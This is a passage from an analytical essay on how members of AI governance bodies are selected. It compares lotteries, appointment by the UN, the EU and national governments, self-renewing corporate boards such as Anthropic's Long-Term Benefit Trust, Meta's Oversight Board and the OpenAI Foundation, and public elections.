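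One proposal is for the United Nations to commission an assembly of citizens drawn by lot, and for separate groups, including leaders in AI, to design and run it. This is in tension with the aim of taking decisions away from a narrow elite, because whoever designs an assembly can shape what it discusses. The proposal would partly offset this by giving former assembly members seats on the governing body, balanced between richer and poorer parts of the world.

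DemocracyNext adds that drawing lots lets people take turns at responsibility, since not everyone can take part in every decision. It also argues that deliberation takes time, which might slow decisions about AI just enough to make them safer and more legitimate. Slowness would be a handicap in an emergency, though, so this second argument suits setting general rules better than responding to a dangerous model.

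*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Tang (2026), makes a different argument, about trust between rivals. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress at the frontier, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The essay compares this to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. The hunters will catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Each prefers the stag and will wait for it if they trust the others to wait too.

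On this view, AI developers need assurance more than coercion. They need a way to verify what rivals are doing and an observer all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds are unlikely to reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and states might, but members of the public could not inspect a model themselves, so they would still depend on evaluators for the facts. The argument also depends on everyone preferring shared safety to a lead in AI. A government that preferred the lead would keep racing however much it trusted the observer.

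### Objections to rule by lottery

Landemore and the political theorist Alexander Guerrero have both proposed going beyond advisory panels and replacing elected legislators with randomly selected citizens, a system called *lottocracy*. Most of the sharpest objections to sortition concern lottocracy, but several also apply to assemblies with less power.

The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object that lottocracy lacks accountability, because everyone outside the chamber would have to defer to people they neither chose nor can vote out. Athenian magistrates drawn by lot faced regular confidence votes and could be put on trial, but members of a modern assembly face neither. The losing side in an election can also learn how to win the next one, and elections give parties a reason to defend the system.

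Supporters reply that elections are a weaker check than they look. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg largely accepts this, arguing that elected leaders have plenty of room to serve powerful interests on issues that few voters follow. Technical rules for AI are probably such an issue. But the weakness of elections doesn't make a lottery accountable. An advisory assembly largely avoids this problem because elected politicians remain responsible for accepting or rejecting its advice, but it also has much less power.

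Another objection is that the organisers who set an assembly's agenda, choose its experts and write its briefings would control it. Longer terms would let members learn enough to judge for themselves, but the political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick warn that members would then form factions and build careers, much like elected politicians. Shorter terms would make members more dependent on the organisers. Bagg notes that even professional regulators often come to favour an industry when they rely on it for information, and inexperienced citizens are unlikely to resist any better. The risk seems especially high for AI, because many of the experts who could brief an assembly have ties to AI companies.

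Guerrero would address members' lack of technical knowledge by giving each issue its own legislature, so that members need to learn only one field. Bagg replies that issues do not divide so neatly. A chamber for AI alone, for example, might approve new data centres without having to consider electricity prices. Someone would have to set priorities between the chambers, and Bagg fears that organisers would do this behind the scenes, whereas parties at least argue about them in public.

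Bagg says that most ordinary people can judge complicated questions in a well-designed setting. But lawmaking has no fixed limits, so becoming competent across all of it would take years. Adding a randomly selected chamber to an elected one would help, because parties would openly contest the agenda, but the randomly selected members would still have to judge laws in many fields.

### Checking officials instead of writing laws

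Most modern supporters of lotteries value them because the people chosen resemble the public. Bagg's own proposal starts instead from their main historical use, which was to stop powerful factions from controlling who held office. Medieval Italian republics used lotteries for this purpose, often drawing from a small and unrepresentative group. Resemblance is also hard to achieve in a body small enough to hold a discussion. If 60% of the public favoured a rule, a simple random panel of 40 would contain fewer than 20 of its supporters about 7% of the time.

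The political theorist Peter Stone argues that any selection method that allows good reasons to influence the choice, such as a candidate's skill, also allows bad ones, such as a candidate's usefulness to a company. A lottery excludes both, so it makes sense when excluding the bad reasons matters more than keeping the good ones. Bagg thinks this is often true when the task is to check officials for capture. Companies cannot influence who gets drawn, and they can offer less to someone who serves for a week than to an official who may want a job in the industry. Ordinary people are also less likely to share the blind spots of a political class.

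Bagg would therefore leave policy to elected and appointed officials, and create *citizen oversight juries* to review particular decisions. A jury would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, using criteria fixed in advance. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, so the jurors would depend less on a supposedly neutral organiser. An outside group could appeal to a jury, or certain decisions, such as the approval of a very large merger, could go to one automatically. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

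An AI regulator might, for example, allow a company to release a model despite warnings from its own staff. Jurors would decide whether opponents had proved that the regulator favoured the company over a public interest defined in the law. They would not have to decide how safe a model should be in general. Service would be compulsory, as it is for ordinary juries, which would remove most of the distortion caused by relying on volunteers.

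The task would still be difficult if the evidence depended on a disputed safety test, and the two sides might not be evenly matched. An AI company could pay for excellent witnesses to defend a ruling in its favour, while its opponents struggled to find experts without ties to the industry. Bagg suggests combining juries with existing tools such as repaying the costs of successful challengers. Repayment would help with the expense, but not with the shortage of independent experts.

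## Appointment by governments and international organisations

Officials choose the members of most AI governance bodies, and lotteries are still rare. Published criteria and quotas limit the selectors' freedom for both the United Nations and European Union scientific panels, but the two organisations divide the power to choose very differently.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN held a public call for candidates for its Panel on Artificial Intelligence from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them all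 on 12 February 2026.

The founding resolution required the Secretary-General to balance the list by region and sex, include candidates from developing countries, and choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The list had 19 women and 21 men. According to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the two Americans are both academics, one of them retired. The four members who work at large US technology firms must therefore hold other nationalities, so the nationality limit did little to restrict the presence of American companies.

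Governments had disagreed over whether they should be able to nominate members. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June 2025, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees and could choose at most two people of the same nationality. The next draft, dated 17 July, dropped both provisions and instead set a limit of two people per affiliation. The final text, adopted on 26 August, includes the "due consideration" requirement and both limits.

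The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to a government's candidate but need not choose them. This helps countries whose best researchers are little known abroad, but also governments that want a loyal voice on the panel. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee for roughly that reason. Its representative objected that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (UN Regional Information Centre, 2026).

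Ukraine could not vote against that one person, because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. It abstained, as did Tunisia. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against the list, and 117 countries voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

The US objected to the panel itself, which it called a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. No change to the selection process could have answered the first objection, but the second had some merit. The UN published its criteria and named the reviewers, but did not explain in its announcement why it chose these 40 people over more than 2,500 others.

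The reviewers are also in a slightly awkward position. Oweke reports that governments wanted to insulate the panel from the UN's agencies, which compete with one another for money and mandates, and were unwilling to put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of the panel's secretariat. That office nevertheless helped to screen the candidates, and the United Nations now lists it as the coordinator of the secretariat, which includes staff from the other two reviewing bodies. The secretariat does not direct the panel's research or approve its findings. But the resolution does not rule out second terms, and the same officials might review any member who wants one.

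### How the EU filled 60 seats

The EU took 50 weeks. The European Commission opened its call on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview of the panel. More than 1,000 people applied, reports the University of Hamburg (2026), one of whose professors won a seat. In terms of the five parts of a selection method, the two panels compare as follows:

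| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Experts from any country, except UN staff | Experts with no current job or contract at an AI provider |
| Nomination | Open call, with due consideration for governments' nominees | Open call; a public authority may vouch for an applicant's expertise |
| Selector | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly votes on it | The Commission |
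| Term | Three years, all ending on 11 February 2029 | Two years, renewable |
| Removal | No rule in the founding resolution | The Commission, on listed grounds |

The Commission has far more power over its panel than Guterres has over the UN's. It consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states, about the number of seats, but nobody had to confirm its choice of members. It also decides whether to renew their terms. The panel proposes a chair, but the Commission appoints them. The Commission also assigns members to tasks, and they are paid only for tasks its AI Office requested.

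This matters because part of the panel's job is to tell the AI Office things it may not want to hear. If a simple majority of members agree, the panel can issue a formal alert that a model poses a risk across the EU. Members can also start work on an alert without being asked, which makes it somewhat harder for the AI Office to avoid hearing about a risk. But a member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel to request information from a company, and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

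Applicants who met the criteria but were not appointed went on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. If a member leaves, the Commission can appoint a replacement from the list without another year-long search. But the list also makes members easier to replace, which could make them slightly more cautious about annoying the Commission.

### What the nationality rules cost

The EU's rules call for at least one and at most three members from each of 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these countries must also hold at least four-fifths of the seats. For a panel of 60, the rules divide the seats like this:

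- The minimum of one per country can fix the nationality of 30 seats in advance.
- The four-fifths rule reserves 48 seats for the 30 countries, so another 18 must go to their nationals.
- The remaining 12 can go to people from anywhere.

The minimum applies only if a country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. The European Commission's list has 49 members from 29 of the 30 countries, with nobody from Liechtenstein. The other 11 members include two Canadians, two Americans and two Britons. That is one seat below the maximum for outsiders, which suggests that the Commission might have chosen more of them if the rules had allowed it.

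How much merit the panel loses depends on how many good applicants each country has. Suppose that exactly 1,000 people apply, that the Commission can rank them all by merit, and that applicants from every country are equally good on average. Without a minimum, the top 60 would win the seats. The chance that a country with *n* applicants would have nobody among them is:

C(940, *n*) ÷ C(1000, *n*)

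If that happens, the minimum brings in the country's best applicant, whose average rank is 60 + 941 ÷ (*n* + 1).

| Applicants from the country | Chance of nobody in the top 60 | Average rank of the person brought in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 217th |
| 10 | 54% | 146th |
| 20 | 29% | 105th |

For a country with ten applicants, the minimum would change the outcome about half the time, but the person it brought in would typically still rank in the top 15%. That seems a modest drawback. The maximum of three could exclude more people. A country with 150 applicants would have about nine in the top 60 on average, six of whom would lose their seats. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all reached the maximum, though it is impossible to tell from the membership list how many better candidates they had in reserve.

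In practice the rules probably do less harm than this, because they are based on nationality rather than residence. A Swede who works at a laboratory in California still counts as Swedish. But the harm could be greater in narrow fields. If only a handful of applicants know how to protect a model from theft, and most of them are German, the Commission may have to leave good ones out.

The minimum also has a practical benefit, since national authorities can ask the panel for help with enforcement and may find it useful to have a member who knows their country's language and institutions. But spreading seats across countries does not guarantee a range of opinions. The European research network ELLIS (2026) reports that ten of the 60 members are affiliated with it.

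### Loyalty and competence

Nationality rules limit a selector's choice openly and by a known amount. A preference for loyal people is harder to see. It can be legitimate, since voters elect a government partly for its programme, and the government needs officials who will carry it out. But a selector who gives weight to loyalty must usually give less to competence.

An invented example shows how much selecting for loyalty can lower the competence of the person appointed. Suppose a minister has ten candidates for one seat, and that their competence and loyalty are normally distributed and independent of each other. The table gives the average competence of the person chosen, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

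| How the minister chooses | Average competence |
|---|---|
| By competence alone | 1.54 |
| By competence and loyalty equally | 1.09 |
| By loyalty alone | 0 |
| By loyalty alone, from a shortlist of the three most competent | 1.07 |

Giving loyalty and competence equal weight loses almost a third of the benefit of having ten candidates to choose from. This is roughly equivalent to choosing on competence alone from only four or five. The loss is greater if loyal candidates tend to be less competent. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, equal weighting gives an average competence of only 0.77.

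Several studies have tried to measure the effect in real governments. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, using grades given by the George W. Bush administration's budget office. The grades ran from 0 to 100 and covered each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. The appointees' programmes scored systematically lower.

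On average, the appointees had more education and more management experience outside government than the career managers, but neither was associated with better scores. Scores were better for managers with experience in the same bureau and more time in the job, and the career managers had more of both. The president's own budget office gave the grades, so it had little reason to mark the president's appointees down. Appointees may have received harder programmes, though, and Lewis could adjust only for differences he could measure.

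This is a reason to doubt that a famous researcher or successful founder will necessarily run an AI regulator well. But nobody has long experience inside a new agency, so a government setting one up would have to look for people who have run similar regulators.

Patronage can also change how people behave once they have the job. In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), the economist Guo Xu studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. A minister in London decided which colony each governor would run. Because ministers changed often, the same governor might have family or school ties to his superior in some years and not in others. Xu could therefore compare each governor with himself over time, which largely rules out the explanation that well-connected men were less able.

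British colonial governors with ties to the minister were more likely to get colonies that paid higher salaries. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less, presumably because their connections meant they had less need to impress anyone. Both the favouritism and the gap in performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930.

Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso found a similar problem with public hiring in Brazil. Their *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020) uses employment records for the country's public employees from 1997 to 2014 to compare supporters of parties that narrowly won a local election with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. Because the elections were so close, the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Supporters of the winners were considerably more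 likely to get public jobs, both in offices and in front-line services, and politically motivated hiring brought in less competent people.

All this evidence concerns paid jobs, often with power over money or services. A part-time seat on an advisory panel is less valuable, so a selector has less to gain by giving it to a supporter. But an advisory panel can give a government the appearance of scientific backing, and a government that wants that badly enough may replace the whole panel.

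### The vaccine panel

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 of the committee's independent experts and began appointing replacements. The new committee voted to weaken several recommendations, including those on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots.

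The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had broken a law that requires advisory committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people for a committee of vaccine experts. According to History of Vaccines, an educational website, the judge found that only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The order suspended 13 appointments. It also suspended every vote the new committee had cast, according to *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) by AAI, an association of immunologists. A separate part of the order blocked the CDC's cuts to the childhood vaccination schedule.

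However, the order did not bring back the 17 dismissed experts, so the committee had too few members to act. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that by 6 October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government appealed only against the block on appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), its lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the October hearing, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, also criticised the order for not explaining why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees.

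A legal standard for members' qualifications can therefore work, but slowly. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, and the new committee voted in that time. A requirement for "balance" is also vague, so its meaning can be disputed in court. An AI panel would be easier to defend if the law listed specific qualifications, as the EU's call for candidates does, and stated what should happen to the panel's work while a court decides.

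The case also shows a gap in rules that cover only appointment. The court could examine whether the new members were fit to serve, but its order left the dismissals in place. A minister who can dismiss a panel whenever its advice is unwelcome has some power over every member, including those the minister did not appoint.

### Firing regulators

Dismissal is a larger problem for a regulator, which can make binding decisions. For 90 years, US law let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal at will. A president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

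On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three, in a case about President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses some of that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court held that executive power includes making binding rules about private conduct, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court.

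Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now unlikely to survive. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenting judges asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to apply the ruling to other officials.

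A US regulator that could fine AI companies or stop them from releasing a model would almost certainly be using executive power. Congress could give its leaders ten-year terms, but a president could still dismiss them at any time. In the majority's view, this makes the regulator more democratic, because voters can hold the president responsible for what it does. But Bagg's doubt about elections applies here too, since few voters follow technical rules for AI.

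Members of a body that only assesses evidence could have more protection from removal. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) allows Congress to set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore probably create an AI assessment panel that reported to it and whose members the president could not remove, as long as the panel had no enforcement power. This would suit a scientific panel reasonably well, but it would separate the experts from the people who act on their advice.

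### Comparing the safeguards

*Staggered terms*, which end at different times, prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once. If terms last *T* years and an equal share of seats comes up every year, a government in office for four years fills 4/*T* of them, so terms must last at least eight years to deny it a majority. Eight years is a long time in AI. A member appointed in late 2018 would have taken office before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and would only now be leaving. Neither the UN nor the EU staggers terms, so whoever is UN Secretary-General in early 2029 will be able to propose 40 new names.

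Staggered terms also do little without protection against dismissal. Federal Reserve governors have both. Their 14-year terms expire two years apart, so a president normally fills two of the seven seats in a four-year term, plus any that become vacant early. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can still stagger the terms of an AI regulator's members, but it probably cannot stop a president from dismissing them.

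*Outside nominating committees* act earlier, by limiting whom the selector can choose. In the example of the ten candidates, a minister who cared only about loyalty but had to choose from a shortlist of three got almost the same competence as one who chose freely and weighed loyalty and competence equally. England and Wales restrict the choice further for judges. An independent commission recommends one person for each post, and the minister can reject the recommendation but cannot choose someone else.

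The example assumes that the committee can recognise competence and has no favourites. In AI, the nominators would probably come from the same small circle as the candidates, and somebody has to appoint them too. The review of applications by three UN bodies was a mild version of this safeguard, but Guterres did not have to choose from a published shortlist.

*Confirmation votes* give a second institution a veto, and their effect depends on whether it votes on members together or separately. The General Assembly voted on a single list, so a country that disliked one expert had to oppose the other 39 too. This shielded individual scientists from quarrels between their governments, but it also made unsuitable candidates harder to reject. The US Senate votes on individual nominees for senior posts. A president who expects a hard vote may choose a more acceptable candidate, though senators can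 also reject a good one for party reasons.

*Fixed grounds for dismissal* protect members best when the grounds are narrow and someone other than the selector applies them. The EU's regulation lets the Commission dismiss a member who resigns, loses their independence or breaks confidentiality. The Commission's call for candidates adds a vaguer ground, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions. This could apply to a member who never attends, but a hostile Commission could also use it against one who keeps disagreeing. The Commission itself decides whether any of these grounds has been met.

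The UN has the opposite problem, because its resolution contains no way to remove a panel member. One who turned out to have a serious conflict of interest could presumably stay until 2029. The General Assembly can decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel continues, but closing it would be a clumsy way to deal with one bad member. The possibility of closure might also discourage the other members from publishing findings that many governments dislike.

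Congress also has tools that do not depend on removal. It could require a *quorum*, a minimum number of members who must be present before an agency can act. If a president dismissed too many members, the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Congress could also require a supermajority for important decisions. Most such commissions give the president's party only a bare majority of seats, so a decision would need at least one vote from outside that party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make agencies slow or unable to act.

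Who benefits from that paralysis depends on whether companies need the agency's approval before releasing an AI model. If they do, an agency without a quorum blocks every release, and the industry will press for new members quickly. If companies can release models unless the agency objects, a president who wants no regulation can get it by dismissing members and nominating nobody.

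## Boards chosen by companies or by their own members

Under co-optation, a founder or company chooses the first members, who then choose their own successors. Many charities and private universities work this way, as do some of the bodies that oversee technology companies. Outsiders have no power to replace the members, whereas a government that appoints a panel can usually replace it when the terms end, if not sooner.

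| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Chosen by the company's board | Four co-chairs chosen by the company, the rest by both together | The original non-profit's directors, nearly all since replaced |
| Successors | Chosen by the trustees, in consultation with the company | Chosen by a committee of the board | Chosen by the existing directors |
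| Who can remove members | Trustees can decline to renew a one-year term; a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Trust | Separate trustees, for breaking a code of conduct | Not the investors; state attorneys general can intervene |

A founder's first choices can shape a board even after the people chosen have left. Suppose a founder appoints a board of five that fills vacancies by majority vote, with departing members voting too, and three of the five always prefer people who think as they do. Every new member will share the majority's outlook, so the whole board will share it once the other two have left. If someone instead drew five people at random from a field in which 60% had that outlook, all five would share it only about 8% of the time.

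### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue those directors, so the directors still have good reason to put profit first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents a trust of that name as a remedy. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The company expected the trustees to make sure that its leaders took extreme risks seriously, for example by testing future models carefully before release, but not to intervene in ordinary business.

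Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their successors. According to a later Anthropic announcement, they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", which could mean anything from informing the company as a courtesy to giving it something close to a veto. Trustees may have no financial stake in the company. This removes an obvious reason to favour profit, but they could still be influenced by friendship with the founders or gratitude to them.

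The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three ran non-profits. By October 2026 only one of the five, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Shah's fellow trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

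The trustees did not just pick people like themselves. But none of the four made their name in AI safety research, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though a body whose main job is to choose directors may need skill at judging executives more than skill at testing models.

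Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust started with the right to elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and gained more seats over time. The clearest recorded use of its power came in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's choices now made up a majority of the board.

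The Trust lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trustees had still not filled the seat on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had the power to break ties. The Trust was entitled to a majority but went without one for more than four months because it had not appointed a replacement.

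### The founders' votes

The public offering closed in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion. The buyers got almost no control, because a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters outside the Trust's control, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes this as the first time Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes.

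The founders keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other shares. According to Lichtenberg, the special share follows the public's votes if most of the founders cannot agree, and disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no end date, so its relative power should grow as founders leave.

For now, the Trust and the founders together choose the whole board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It is less clear whether the Trust can stop a major decision. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can, under rules the company had not disclosed. In its 2023 announcement,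 the company promised only advance notice of certain actions, which would at least give the Trust's directors time to object.

According to the same announcement, changes to the Trust normally require the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But a "failsafe" lets stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent by a large enough supermajority, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains power. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This objection was hard to answer while the size of the supermajority remained secret.

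Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If so, the people best placed to overrule the trustees are the ones whose work the trustees are supposed to oversee. Employees might defend the Trust against the founders, since many joined Anthropic for its mission. But they also own stock, and holding back a profitable model would cost them money.

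### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board judges posts and accounts on social media rather than AI models, but it has a longer public record than either of the other bodies. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other 16 original members. The 20 members included a former prime minister of Denmark, a former editor of the *Guardian*, and several specialists in constitutional law and human rights. Their expertise suited disputes about speech, but few of them could have examined the software that decides which posts people see.

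Facebook put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that it could not cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. A committee of the board chooses new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided a case. Scientists on the EU's panel have weaker protection, because the European Commission can dismiss them on vaguer grounds. But Facebook appointed the first trustees, and the board needs more money from the company whenever the fund runs low.

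The board used its power against the company in May 2021, in a case about Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook had suspended them indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years.

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but had no power to reverse the changes, and a more independent way of choosing its members would not have given it that power.

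### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has appointed every director of the company, while the Foundation's own directors choose their successors. Its Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, can veto decisions that affect safety. At the time of the restructuring, the committee had strong expertise in AI and security. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

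The committee's independence is more doubtful. Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who choose the company's directors have chosen themselves. Kolter was an exception, as he did not sit on the company's board. He later declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee has never used its veto, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it had no need to or did not dare to.

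The Foundation's predecessor did use its power on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

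Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had chosen the present board. This may overstate Altman's role, since at least one director from before the crisis stayed on. But later directors knew what had happened to their predecessors, and anyone who seemed likely to repeat their attempt would probably not have been chosen.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Most critics of such bodies expect them to be too weak, because AI companies need investors' money and many employees own shares. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these bodies can also be too strong. "Benefiting humanity" is so open-ended that nobody can tie members' pay to it, and little prevents members from doing serious damage if investors cannot dismiss them either.

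Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the firm in 2000, it agreed to a self-renewing board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the board settled their differences in private for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

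Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI, where the directors endangered the investors' money and left Altman more secure than before. They note that several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

The parallel is useful, but it does not show that co-optation caused the failure at OpenAI. The employees could have made the same threat to directors chosen by a minister or by lot. But a board that chooses its own members has no one outside it to take its side. Directors chosen by a parliament could at least have claimed to speak for the public, though it is hard to know whether that would have swayed 770 employees with valuable shares.

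Two other companies suggest that self-renewal can work well when the goal is easy to check. The self-renewing trustees who control the chocolate maker Hershey use its profits to support a school. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, uses its share of the profits largely for research and humanitarian work. In both cases the guardians and the investors want the company to make money. Fried and Reiter therefore find these examples little reassurance about OpenAI, whose guardians may have to give up profits for safety.

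Co-optation has not given the AI companies' boards the continuity that its supporters can cite in its favor. Only one of the first five members of Anthropic's Trust stayed for three years, and OpenAI's board lost all but one of its members after a single dispute. Ben & Jerry's did better for two decades, until a new parent company, Magnum, took control. According to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026), Magnum declared that the board's chair no longer met the criteria for membership. Board members' right to choose their successors is much weaker if someone else can decide who is eligible.

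A better argument for letting members choose new members is that they know the work and can often judge a candidate better than voters could. All three bodies attracted accomplished people. Yet the Trust's experience suggests that members may also let their body lose an important skill. Reserving one seat for someone with experience of AI safety research would prevent that without giving outsiders control over the choice.

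Elections also have little effect on these bodies. No health secretary could have replaced Anthropic's trustees the way Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the members of the US vaccine committee. But the bodies are still open to pressure from founders, staff and investors, whose interests are narrower than those of voters. Their records show more evidence of dependence on the company than of the usual worry, that members will choose people like themselves. Drawing an ethics board by lot, as some reformers propose, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

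Investors can end Anthropic's Trust, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". This limits the damage that reckless trustees could do, but it constrains conscientious trustees just as much. Fried and Reiter add that even well-chosen guardians may achieve little if only one or two companies have them, because rivals without guardians will take up the profitable projects they refuse. Governments could require every leading developer to have such a body, but they would then have good reason to want a say in choosing its members.

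## Election by the public, by members or by proxies

Elections give outsiders a power over a body's members that they lack when trustees choose their own successors. Voters can *select* the candidates they expect to serve them well, and they can *discipline* officials, because an official who wants a second term has a reason to please them during the first. A one-term limit allows selection without discipline. Some American states use roughly the opposite arrangement, discipline without selection, for their judges. The governor appoints them from a commission's list, and voters later decide only whether to keep them.

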